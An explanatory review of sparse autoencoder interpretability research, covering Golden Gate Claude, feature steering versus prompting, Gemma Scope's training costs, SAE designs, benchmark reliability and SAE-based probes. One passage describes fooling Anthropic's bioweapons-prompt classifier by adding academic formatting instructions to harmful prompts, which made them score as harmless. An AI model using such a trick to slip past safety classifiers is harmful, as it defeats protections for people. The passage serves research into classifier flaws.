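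Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly were. Their dictionaries were also incomplete. For example, Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Finding every feature in every layer would probably take much more compute than training the model.

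"Scaling Monosemanticity" measured whether the bridge is really present when the bridge feature fires. Apart from a basic check, it did not measure how reliably the feature fires when the bridge is present. The paper described this as hard because it requires an unbiased collection of text about the concept. A labelled test set of the kind people use to score baselines such as probes would have given a rough answer for at least the simple concepts.

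### How clamping works

To make the model fixate on the bridge, the researchers "clamped" the bridge latent, which means holding it at a fixed value while the model runs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the procedure out as equations. In the notation used earlier for SAEs, it goes as follows:

1. Take the activation $x$ at the chosen layer and compute the latents $h$.
2. Decode them to get the reconstruction $x'$, and save the error $e = x - x'$.
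3. Replace the chosen latent $h_f$ with a fixed value $\alpha$ and leave the other latents alone.
4. Decode the edited latents and add $e$ back.
5. Pass the result on to the rest of the model, and do the same at every token, including those of the user's question.

Since the decoder just adds up directions, nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - h_f)\,w_f$$

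where $w_f$ is the direction of the chosen latent. The toy SAE from the first section shows this with numbers. For the activation (4, 2.73) it gave $h$ = (1, 1, 0) and the reconstruction (3.5, 1.87), so the error is (0.5, 0.86). Clamping the first latent at 10 changes the decoder's output to (12.5, 1.87), and adding the error back gives (13, 2.73). That is the original activation plus nine times the latent's direction, (1, 0).

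A poor reconstruction does no harm here because the procedure adds the reconstruction error back. Clamping is ordinary steering with a strength that depends on how active the latent already is. The last part of the procedure is therefore not specific to SAEs, and a researcher could run the same experiment with a difference-in-means vector in place of $w_f$.

Templeton and colleagues set the bridge latent to ten times the highest value they had seen in the SAE's training data. Interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range. They suspect this is because they changed one latent at a time, whereas in normal text several related latents are active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token forever.

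### What the bridge proved and what it left untested

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which announced the public version, gave examples of the model's responses. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

The demonstration is good evidence that the bridge direction has a causal effect on what the model writes. The researchers had labeled the latent by looking at text that activates it. They then activated it in conversations where it would have been inactive, and the output changed as expected from the label.

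Telling Claude to talk about the bridge would have worked too, but it would have revealed nothing about the latent, and it does not explain why clamping the latent worked. Templeton and colleagues say they steered the model mainly to confirm that features have the effects they expected, not to improve on other ways of steering. The demonstration was legitimate for that purpose and needed no prompt for comparison. The missing baseline matters only if someone takes the demonstration as evidence that clamping is a good way to *control* a model.

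Anthropic's announcement encouraged people to take it that way. The company stressed that it had not asked the model to play-act, added a system prompt (a standing instruction that accompanies every conversation) or fine-tuned the model with extra training. Instead, it had made "a precise, surgical change" to the activations. It did not report whether either of the obvious alternatives, prompting and fine-tuning, produces the same behaviour, or does so with less damage to the model's answers.

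Steering also did some damage to the model's answers. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison asked the public version for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. He recounts in *Golden Gate Claude* that the recipe called for wiping away any fog and pouring the chocolate "over the bridge/brick combination". A model prompted to mention the bridge could probably have done so and still produced a usable recipe. Anyone with access to the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet could have checked this in a few minutes. Only Anthropic could compare the latent with other directions, because outsiders could not read or edit the model's activations.

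The closest thing to the missing test came later, when dlouapre, in *Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce the demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using an SAE latent for the Eiffel Tower. dlouapre compared steering with a system prompt that told the model to refer to the tower in every response. A language model graded the answers to 400 requests on whether they included the tower, followed the request and read fluently, using a scale from 0 to 2 for each. The prompted model got a combined score of 1.67 and the steered model got 0.44. An answer's combined score is zero if any of its three grades is zero, which penalizes steering heavily. On fluency alone, the prompted model scored 1.55 and the steered model 0.78.

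Clamping worked better than adding the direction, and discouraging repetition also helped, but prompting still worked better. Llama's output also broke down under much weaker steering than Claude's. The best strength for Llama was about twice the latent's natural maximum, and anything above four times nearly always produced gibberish. Clamping may therefore degrade a large model less than this experiment suggests. The experiment also covered only one concept, and dlouapre didn't test a difference-in-means vector.

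### The comparison in the appendix

*Scaling Monosemanticity* contained one easily missed comparison with a simple method. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that had steered the model successfully and built a difference-in-means steering vector for each. They built each vector from one or two positive and negative examples, in most cases the same ones they had used to find the feature. They then adjusted the strength by hand and judged the outputs by eye.

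| Outcome | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Both methods steered about equally well | Gender bias, agreement |
| Only the feature steered usefully | Secrecy, flattery, code errors, self-improving AI, making methamphetamine |

They also looked at the text on which these difference vectors were most active and could not interpret any of them.

SAEs won five of the seven comparisons and drew the other two, but the set-up made it hard for them to lose. All seven concepts were ones where feature steering had already worked, so difference-in-means could at best draw. It also had only one or two examples to work from, which is very few for that method. Two short texts differ in wording, length and topic as well as in the concept of interest, and the difference between their activations includes all of that. With more examples, such as the 144 per concept in AxBench, the accidental differences average out.

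Templeton and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They described the experiment as qualitative and wrote that, with more examples, the other methods might match or outperform features. They argued for SAEs mainly on the grounds of convenience and discovery. Finding a direction in a trained dictionary takes only a prompt or two, and the search may turn up something unexpected, like the internal-conflict feature in the deception case. These advantages are real but don't apply very well to the Golden Gate Bridge, which anyone could have named in advance. The bridge was also not among the seven concepts.

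Elsewhere the researchers came close to comparing features with a probe. To find the feature for insecure code, they fitted a linear classifier to the latents' activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. They already had the labels to fit the same classifier to the original activations, which would have been a proper baseline for detection, but they only wanted the classifier to help them find a feature. The paper never compares features with prompts.

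### How the demonstration spread

Anthropic launched the public version of Golden Gate Claude with a social media post on 23 May 2024. TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* relayed the post and explained how to try the model, which was available for about 24 hours. Anthropic filed its announcement under "Product". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a short post on the paper, Willison wrote of "Big advances" and highlighted the features for flattery and sarcastic praise. *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, on the United Nations University blog, called the research a significant step forward that would help make AI more trustworthy.

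The demonstration spread widely because anybody could talk to a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge and see that the method did something. The cautions in the paper, and an appendix with seven comparisons judged by eye, didn't have that appeal.

Some researchers were less impressed, including Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety at MIT. In forum posts in 2023, he had argued that interpretability tools should be judged by how well they do against competing tools on problems that engineers care about. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. When the paper came out, he judged that the three he had rated most likely had come true. These were essentially that the paper would present interesting features, use them to edit the model and give a proof of concept for a useful type of task. The other seven had not come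 true, including a prediction that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods can.

Casper gave the paper $1-p$ points for each thing it had done and $-p$ for each thing it had not, where $p$ was the probability he had assigned to it. The total was −0.74. This equals the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities, so he had expected the paper to do about 3.7 of the ten things, and it did 3. The shortfall is small and Casper was the only judge, so the score is less informative than which things the paper left undone.

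Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, later called Golden Gate Claude the moment that led the whole field to commit fully to SAEs. By his account, people more or less equated interpretability with SAEs from about 23 May 2024 until 26 March 2025, when Google DeepMind published its negative results. On 5 August 2024 he had already written on Twitter that the rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature, because there was no record of empirical successes to justify focusing on them and excluding other options.

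Potts has a stake in this debate, since he co-authored AxBench, the benchmark on which SAEs did badly, and works on a competing family of methods. I still think his objection was close to right. The main exception is the work by Marks and colleagues on removing bias from classifiers, which had appeared in March 2024. But his claim about the turning point seems too strong. Templeton and colleagues could already cite many SAE papers that followed the 2023 results, including some that introduced new designs or ready-made SAEs for GPT-2. The demonstration more likely sped up a movement that was well under way.

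### Anthropic's test of steering against social bias

Five months later, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a much more careful study of the same technique. Esin Durmus and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. They checked the model's general abilities with two multiple-choice knowledge tests. To measure bias, they used BBQ, a standard set of questions covering nine kinds of social bias, and added questions on abortion and immigration. The results are somewhat noisy because they sampled only ten answers to each question.

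Strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's abilities, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range for all 29 features. The strengths appear to be multiples of the feature's natural maximum, as in May. If so, the paper's setting of 10 for the bridge was well outside the range in which the model works properly.

Within that range, features often did roughly what their labels suggest. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Turning a feature for multiple perspectives up from 0 to 5 reduced the score for age bias by 17% and the score for disability bias by 7%. But some side effects were larger than the intended effects:

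- A feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.
- The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9.

Durmus and colleagues concluded that the text on which a feature fires is an unreliable guide to what steering with it will do, so "surgical" is the wrong word for this kind of steering. Their finding weakens the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration as a general argument, because the two happened to match in that case.

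The study also included the comparison with prompts that had been missing in May. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024), Durmus and colleagues report what happened when they simply told the model what to think. They wrote five instructions on each topic, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. The instructions about abortion had these effects:

| Instruction on abortion | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
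|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |

Between the lowest and highest rows, the prompts change anti-abortion answers by about 70 points, compared with 50 for the anti-abortion feature. Their side effect on immigration answers is also larger, at 35 points compared with 21.6. The side effect is about half the size of the intended effect for the prompts and a little over two fifths for the feature. So the prompts influenced the answers more and were about as precise.

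Durmus and colleagues fairly call the comparison "not clear-cut". They tried only a few prompts and reported no tests of the prompted model's general ability. The table also has some odd reversals, such as the strongest anti-abortion instruction producing fewer anti-abortion answers than the milder one. Still, only matching prompting is a poor result for a method that first requires an SAE with 34 million latents, when the alternative is to write a paragraph of instructions. They did not test steering vectors made from labelled examples, and listed that as future work.

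Other studies of feature steering found similar side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that turning up features to make a model refuse harmful requests lowered its scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares prompts with an automatic steering tool from the company Goodfire and reports that steered text tended to lose coherence.

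## Gemma Scope and the cost of training sparse autoencoders

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat its experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. A simple method such as difference-in-means needs only some easily obtained labelled examples. Researchers were also competing in 2024 to design better SAEs, which they judged mostly by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations. Probes couldn't be compared on that measure because they don't reconstruct activations.

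### What Google DeepMind released

Earlier SAEs for capable models usually covered a single layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs for every layer of two models, at three places in each layer: the residual stream, the MLP output, and the attention output (attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens). The team wanted full coverage so that researchers could trace a computation from one layer to the next.

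| Gemma 2 model | Coverage | Latents per SAE | Training tokens per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | All 26 layers, three places each | 16,384 or 65,536 | 4 or 8 billion |
| 9B | All 42 layers, three places each | 16,384 or 131,072 | 4 or 8 billion |
| 9B, chat version | Residual stream at 3 layers | 16,384 or 131,072 | 4 or 8 billion |
| 27B | Residual stream at 3 of 46 layers | 131,072 | 8 billion |

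A few layers of the 2B and 9B models also have SAEs of other sizes. The largest have about a million latents and were trained on 16 billion tokens. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, though many of the latents probably overlap. Most of the SAEs come in several versions with different levels of sparsity, which brings the total to more than 2,000.

The team ran Gemma 2 on the training text and saved the activations to disk so it could train many SAEs on the same data. For the 9B model, 8 billion activations from one place in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, or roughly 22 million gigabytes.

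### What the training cost, and what labels cost

Lieberum and colleagues give no price in dollars. Potts, the AxBench co-author, has estimated the cost of the training compute:

1. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²².
2. A suitable chip, such as Google's TPU v5e, can do about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In practice it might manage half of that, or 10¹⁴.
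3. The job therefore takes 6.3 × 10⁸ chip-seconds, or about 175,000 chip-hours.
4. At cloud prices of $1.20 to $2.00 per chip-hour, that comes to between $210,000 and $350,000.

The second step is the least certain. Half of peak speed is realistic, since Lieberum and colleagues report 50.8% for one of their SAEs. But Potts assumes 16-bit arithmetic, while Lieberum's team used 32-bit numbers and trained most of the SAEs on an older chip, the TPUv3. Potts notes that this may make the estimate too low. It could also be too high, because Google owns its chips and probably paid less than cloud prices. The estimate leaves out the cost of running Gemma 2 to produce the activations and of storing them.

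The estimate averages $105 to $175 per SAE across 2,000 SAEs. Individual costs vary widely because they grow with both the number of latents and the number of training tokens. For the same model, an SAE with a million latents trained on 16 billion tokens costs about 256 times as much as one with 16,384 latents trained on 4 billion. Training one of the smallest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B takes about five chip-hours at Potts's assumed speed, using the usual rule of six operations per weight per token.

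Labelled data cost far less than training sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues give a price of under a cent for a concept's 144 examples. At that price, labels for all 500 concepts in their main test cost at most $4.32.

| Purchase | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| All of Gemma Scope (training compute only) | $210,000–350,000 |
| An average SAE from it | $105–175 |
| One of its smallest SAEs | $6–10 |
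| Labelled examples for 500 concepts | Under $5 |
| Labelled examples for one concept | Under 1 cent |

The costs in the first and last rows differ enormously, but they cover very different things. Spread over the 30 million latents of the main release, Potts's estimate also comes to about a cent per latent. However, a researcher can buy labels for a single concept, whereas an SAE comes with thousands of latents whether or not anyone needs them.

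The price of labels also leaves out some work. Someone has to run the model on the examples to collect activations, which takes little compute for 144 short texts. Someone should also check that the examples show the concept, which is easy for the Golden Gate Bridge but hard for something like deception, because a language model's invented examples may not resemble real deception.

The price of a supervised method also excludes the work of thinking of concepts, where SAEs have the advantage. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, but they point out that adding a new concept to a supervised method requires no retraining. With an SAE, a researcher who suspects that a concept is missing may have to train another dictionary. Potts argues that this expense weakens the case for SAEs as a tool for open-ended discovery.

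### Did the expense discourage comparisons?

The sunk-cost explanation for the missing baselines is that a team that has spent so much on SAEs might prefer to look for uses for them rather than ask whether a probe would do as well. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, because the team has not said in print that past spending influenced what it tested.

In a progress update from earlier in 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. The update also included some work on steering, in which directions built from SAE latents sometimes, but not always, improved on existing steering vectors. The evaluations in the Gemma Scope paper cover reconstruction, sparsity, how understandable the latents are, and technical matters such as lower numerical precision, but none tests the SAEs on a downstream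 task.

But the researchers did consider baselines. Their list of open problems has a heading on using SAEs for real-world tasks "(compared to fair baselines)", which includes detecting jailbreaks and comparing feature steering with ordinary steering vectors. They expected the collection to make these comparisons possible, so they built it first.

A large collection of SAEs also favours quick automatic measures, because a test that takes an hour per SAE would take 2,000 hours for all of Gemma Scope. The SAEs were meant for many purposes, so no single task was an obvious choice for judging them.

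The sunk-cost explanation fits poorly with what happened next. Less than eight months after Gemma Scope's release, the team that trained it published its own negative results on SAEs and gave SAE research a lower priority. However, Google continued to release SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a 2025 collection that covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It combines SAEs with transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a component's output from its input.

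Gemma Scope let other researchers download SAEs instead of training their own. AxBench and the study of 113 datasets by Kantamneni and colleagues both used its SAEs and appeared within about six months of its release in August 2024. The cost of training may help explain why outsiders rarely compared SAEs with simple baselines on capable models before that release, but it can't explain much afterward.

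Some of the compute may also have been unnecessary. Gemma Scope trained each SAE on at least 4 billion activations. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often came close on reconstruction, and more data did not consistently improve several other measures. But the individual latents depended much more on the amount of data. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched a latent of the 500-million SAE after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Researchers who want a stable list of a model's concepts may therefore need more data than those who only want good scores.

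### The contest between architectures

In 2024, much of the technical work on SAEs tried to fix a flaw in the original design, whose sparsity penalty makes active latents too small. In the toy example from the first section, the correct latent had the value 2, which gave a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 0.2, all from the penalty. If the latent shrinks to 1.95, the reconstruction error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.195. The total loss falls to 0.1975, so training favours the slightly wrong value.

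The main designs differ in how they choose the active latents. The dates are those that Kantamneni and colleagues list.

| Design | Date | How it chooses the active latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the original) | 4 October 2023 | Every latent with a value above zero |
| Gated | 1 May 2024 | A separate gate turns each latent on or off |
| TopK | 6 June 2024 | The $k$ largest on each token |
| JumpReLU | 19 July 2024 | Every latent above its own learned threshold |
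| BatchTopK | 19 July 2024 | The $n \times k$ largest across a batch of $n$ tokens |
| Matryoshka | 19 December 2024 | As in BatchTopK, but smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the activation |

The Gated design applies the penalty only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the values of active latents. TopK needs no penalty, but it gives every token the same number of latents, however complicated the token is. JumpReLU and BatchTopK let the number vary. Large dictionaries also tend to split broad concepts into narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs address this by nesting smaller dictionaries inside the large one. The smaller dictionaries have too few latents to split concepts this way, so they have to keep the broad ones.

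Researchers usually compared these designs by training each one at several levels of sparsity and plotting reconstruction against the average number of active latents, known as L0. A better design reconstructs more accurately at the same L0. A common measure of reconstruction is the loss recovered, on which Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had scored 79% in 2023:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

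where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation.

Zeroing the residual stream damages a model's predictions even more than zeroing a single MLP layer, so the loss-recovered score can greatly overstate an SAE's quality there. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced the TopK design and trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

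The new designs brought technical progress. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as the original design for similar reconstruction. The ordinary SAEs in this comparison had 50% more latents, to offset the extra compute that Gated SAEs need. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of latents that never fire to 7% in their largest SAE; without countermeasures, it could reach 90%. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues reported in *Jumping Ahead* that JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations better than Gated and TopK did at the same sparsity. Later results were closer. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK. The paper also reports how much the language model's predictions worsened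 when reconstructions replaced the real activations. On that measure, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents.

Human raters found latents from the different designs about equally understandable. In the Gated study, raters judged 342 latents without knowing which design most of them came from, and scored each as understandable (2), maybe (1) or not (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lieberum and colleagues also report little difference between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs in human ratings or automated labelling.

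The researchers knew that better reconstruction was not the goal. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, which could have one for every possible activation. Exactly one latent would fire each time and the reconstruction would be perfect, but researchers would learn nothing about the model from it.

They therefore tried other measures, one of which was very close to the missing baseline. They collected 61 labelled datasets for properties such as sentiment and language, and found the single latent that best predicted each label. These latents did better than the best single coordinates of the residual stream, but individual coordinates are a weak baseline, as Cunningham and colleagues had found in 2023. Since the labels and activations were already available, a probe on the whole vector would again have taken very little extra work.

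Researchers worked on reconstruction partly because it is convenient to measure. It needs no labels or human raters, and training already calculates much of it. It also gives a number that later papers can try to beat, while the human ratings kept ending in near ties. Google DeepMind's progress update calls L0 and loss recovered "cheap metrics", and Kantamneni and colleagues describe such proxies as "tractable to optimize for". Nobody has measured how much this convenience influenced researchers' choices, but with such a measure they could make steady progress without asking whether anyone should use an SAE instead of a probe.

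### SAEBench

In March 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, offered a broader way to compare designs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures. Besides reconstruction and automated labelling, these included:

- **Sparse probing:** how well one latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept.
- **Absorption:** whether a latent has unexplained gaps. One for words starting with S, for example, might miss 5% of them because more specific latents have taken them over.
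- **RAVEL:** causal editing, such as changing Paris's country but not its language.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether turning off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue, such as a person's gender when it should identify their profession.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether turning off the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category.

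Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven on reconstruction when few latents were active (low L0), but first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. The original ReLU design was the worst at reconstruction, yet its largest version was the best at detecting a concept with a single latent when more than 200 latents were active at a time. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and labelling scores but made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that improvements on the usual proxy metrics do not reliably lead to better practical performance.

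SAEBench was designed to compare SAEs with one another and does not settle whether to use them at all. Karvonen and colleagues say that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, and that they kept these tasks for variety. For sparse probing, they too compared latents with individual coordinates of the residual stream.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs from this project to test whether newer designs make better detectors. They compared eight designs, each with about 16,000 latents, by fitting classifiers to the 16 most relevant latents on each of their 113 datasets. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. With only eight designs to compare, the test could easily miss a small improvement, but the result makes a large one unlikely.

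### How reliable the benchmarks are

The measures in SAEBench also have problems. In May 2026, David Chanin, who had helped create SAEBench, published an audit of six of them, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He recommends that researchers stop using two, SCR and TPP.

One test was whether scores improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four quite different SAEs and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents turned off at a time, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made an SAE worse. SCR scores also fell for two of the four SAEs at the metric's standard setting of 10 latents.

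Another test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so Chanin could calculate how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered them. On SCR, 11 of the SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions. TPP scores at the standard setting had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the directions.

Chanin also scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, to find out how large a difference between two SAEs must be before a single run of each can detect it:

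| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Comparing similar designs is harder than the table suggests, because training the same design twice also gives different results. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Of 34 measures, counting different settings separately, only seven could distinguish the four variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

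These results weaken some of SAEBench's conclusions. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five measures, including SCR, TPP and absorption, the last of which Chanin did not audit. The broader conclusion that better reconstruction does not reliably improve performance is also less secure, because if a measure is mostly noise, it will not track reconstruction even when reconstruction matters.

The audit also provides a better reason for the old habit of scoring SAEs on reconstruction. No other measure separated SAEs as clearly or fluctuated as little during training, so researchers had good reason to use it to check whether a small change had made any difference, even though reconstruction was not what they ultimately cared about.

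The most reliable alternative in the audit was sparse probing with Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. On the artificial data, sparse probing scores also tracked how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. But sparse probing needs labelled data, which the field had tried to do without, and anyone with those labels can also train an ordinary probe and score it on the same datasets.

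## Classifiers built on features, and what a better probe changed

Most SAE papers before 2025 did not compare latents with a probe trained on the full activation, even when they had the labels to do so. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, published by Anthropic in October 2024, was an early exception. In it, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE latents slightly outperformed ordinary probes on some data. Four months later, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on many more datasets and with better probes, and most of the advantage disappeared.

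### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

The task was to sort prompts related to bioweapons into harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic already had other defences, such as training a model to refuse. The team was interested in classifiers because they might fail on different prompts than those defences, in which case a company could use both.

The researchers fitted logistic regressions either to activations from a model's middle layer or to the SAE latents computed from them. They did this for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had 1 million latents. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic datasets and on one called "human".

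A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation, but the classifier needs a single vector. One solution is to use only the last token's vector. Another is max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each entry across all tokens. The researchers tried both, and max-pooled the raw activations in the same way as the latents.

With max-pooling, the latents did about as well as the raw activations on the synthetic datasets, or slightly better. On the "human" dataset, using the last token worked better than max-pooling, and for Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than the latents. The latents had the clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, such as Korean, Hebrew and base64, where they reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw activations.

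Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat their work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and they called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

Puzzlingly, they also found that a classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents fail to capture, did about as well as one trained on the latents or on the whole activation. They suspected that the sparsity penalty shrinks the latents and so leaves a faint copy of each concept in the error, but they didn't investigate further.

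### Why max-pooling suits latents better than raw activations

A latent is zero on most tokens and positive where its concept appears, so its maximum over a prompt measures how strongly the concept appeared at its peak. A single entry of a raw activation doesn't measure any one concept in this way, because many concepts contribute to it. A probe uses the combination of entries on one token, and max-pooling can destroy that combination by taking each entry from a different token.

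Suppose activations have two entries, and a concept is present to the extent that the first exceeds the second. A probe with weights (1, −1) detects the concept, and so does a latent that computes the same difference and sets negative values to zero.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Max-pooled activation | Max-pooled latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with the concept | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Text without it | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 0 |

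The two texts have identical max-pooled activations, so no classifier that uses only those activations can tell them apart, however much data it gets, although the max-pooled latent separates them easily. A simple remedy would be to apply the probe to every token and then pool its scores.

Real activations have thousands of entries, so max-pooling usually leaves some of the information intact. In Anthropic's experiments, max-pooling improved the raw-activation classifier on the synthetic data compared with using the last token, so the researchers had no obvious sign that their baseline was weak. Kantamneni and colleagues report that max-pooling raw activations worked poorly on their own data, which was more varied.

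Anthropic's team compared latents with single entries in two other experiments. One used decision trees, which split the data on one entry at a time. Trees built on latents did better than trees built on raw activations, though both did worse than logistic regression.

In the other experiment, the researchers attacked the classifiers. They noticed that one latent had a large weight towards "harmless" although it fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics. In the synthetic data, prompts with such instructions happened to be mostly harmless. The researchers added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 results as harmless. This is a good demonstration of how readable latents can help, since this one revealed a real flaw in the training data.

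For comparison, they looked for a similar attack using the raw activations. They picked the individual entries with the largest weights and examined text where those entries were high. This produced polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often. But examining single entries was again the wrong approach. They could instead have run the whole probe over a large body of text and looked at where its score was most extreme, as Kantamneni and colleagues later did with a different dataset.

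### A test on 113 datasets

For a study that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues wanted a task where SAEs had a reasonable chance of helping and success would be hard to fake. They chose probing and collected 113 datasets with two classes each. The tasks range from easy ones, such as detecting the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as telling whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page.

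They ran each text through Google's Gemma 2 9B and took the last token's activation at layer 20. They then tried five ordinary methods:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activation's leading PCA directions
- nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

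Each method got ten settings of its tuning parameters.

For the SAE probes, they encoded the same activations with Gemma Scope SAEs, kept the $k$ latents whose average value differed most between the two classes ($k$ was 16 or 128), and fitted a logistic regression to those. They hoped that a probe using a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn misleading patterns than one using thousands of raw activation entries.

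The most important part of the study's design is the method for choosing between probes. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score would give SAEs an unfair advantage. If ten probes are equally good and each test score has a random error of about 0.01, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.015 too high on average. With 113 datasets, a researcher who does this will find many apparent wins for SAEs.

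Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner with several methods available, who picks whichever does best on validation data (labelled examples set aside for this purpose) and only then looks at its test score. They did this once with the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores is what the practitioner would gain from having SAEs.

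With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAE probes to do worse here, because an SAE discards some of the information in an activation, and an ordinary probe can find the relevant information when good data is plentiful. They therefore made the task harder in four ways.

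| Difficulty | Range tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method on validation data, with and without SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Same |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Out-of-distribution test data | 8 datasets, some with translated text | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

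The last two comparisons are simpler because validation data are a poor guide when their labels are wrong or the test data are of a different kind.

On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any level of the first three difficulties, and they often did worse than logistic regression out of distribution. The researchers got similar results for the first three difficulties on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from Llama Scope. Smith and colleagues also found that linear probes detected out-of-distribution harmful requests better than SAEs did.

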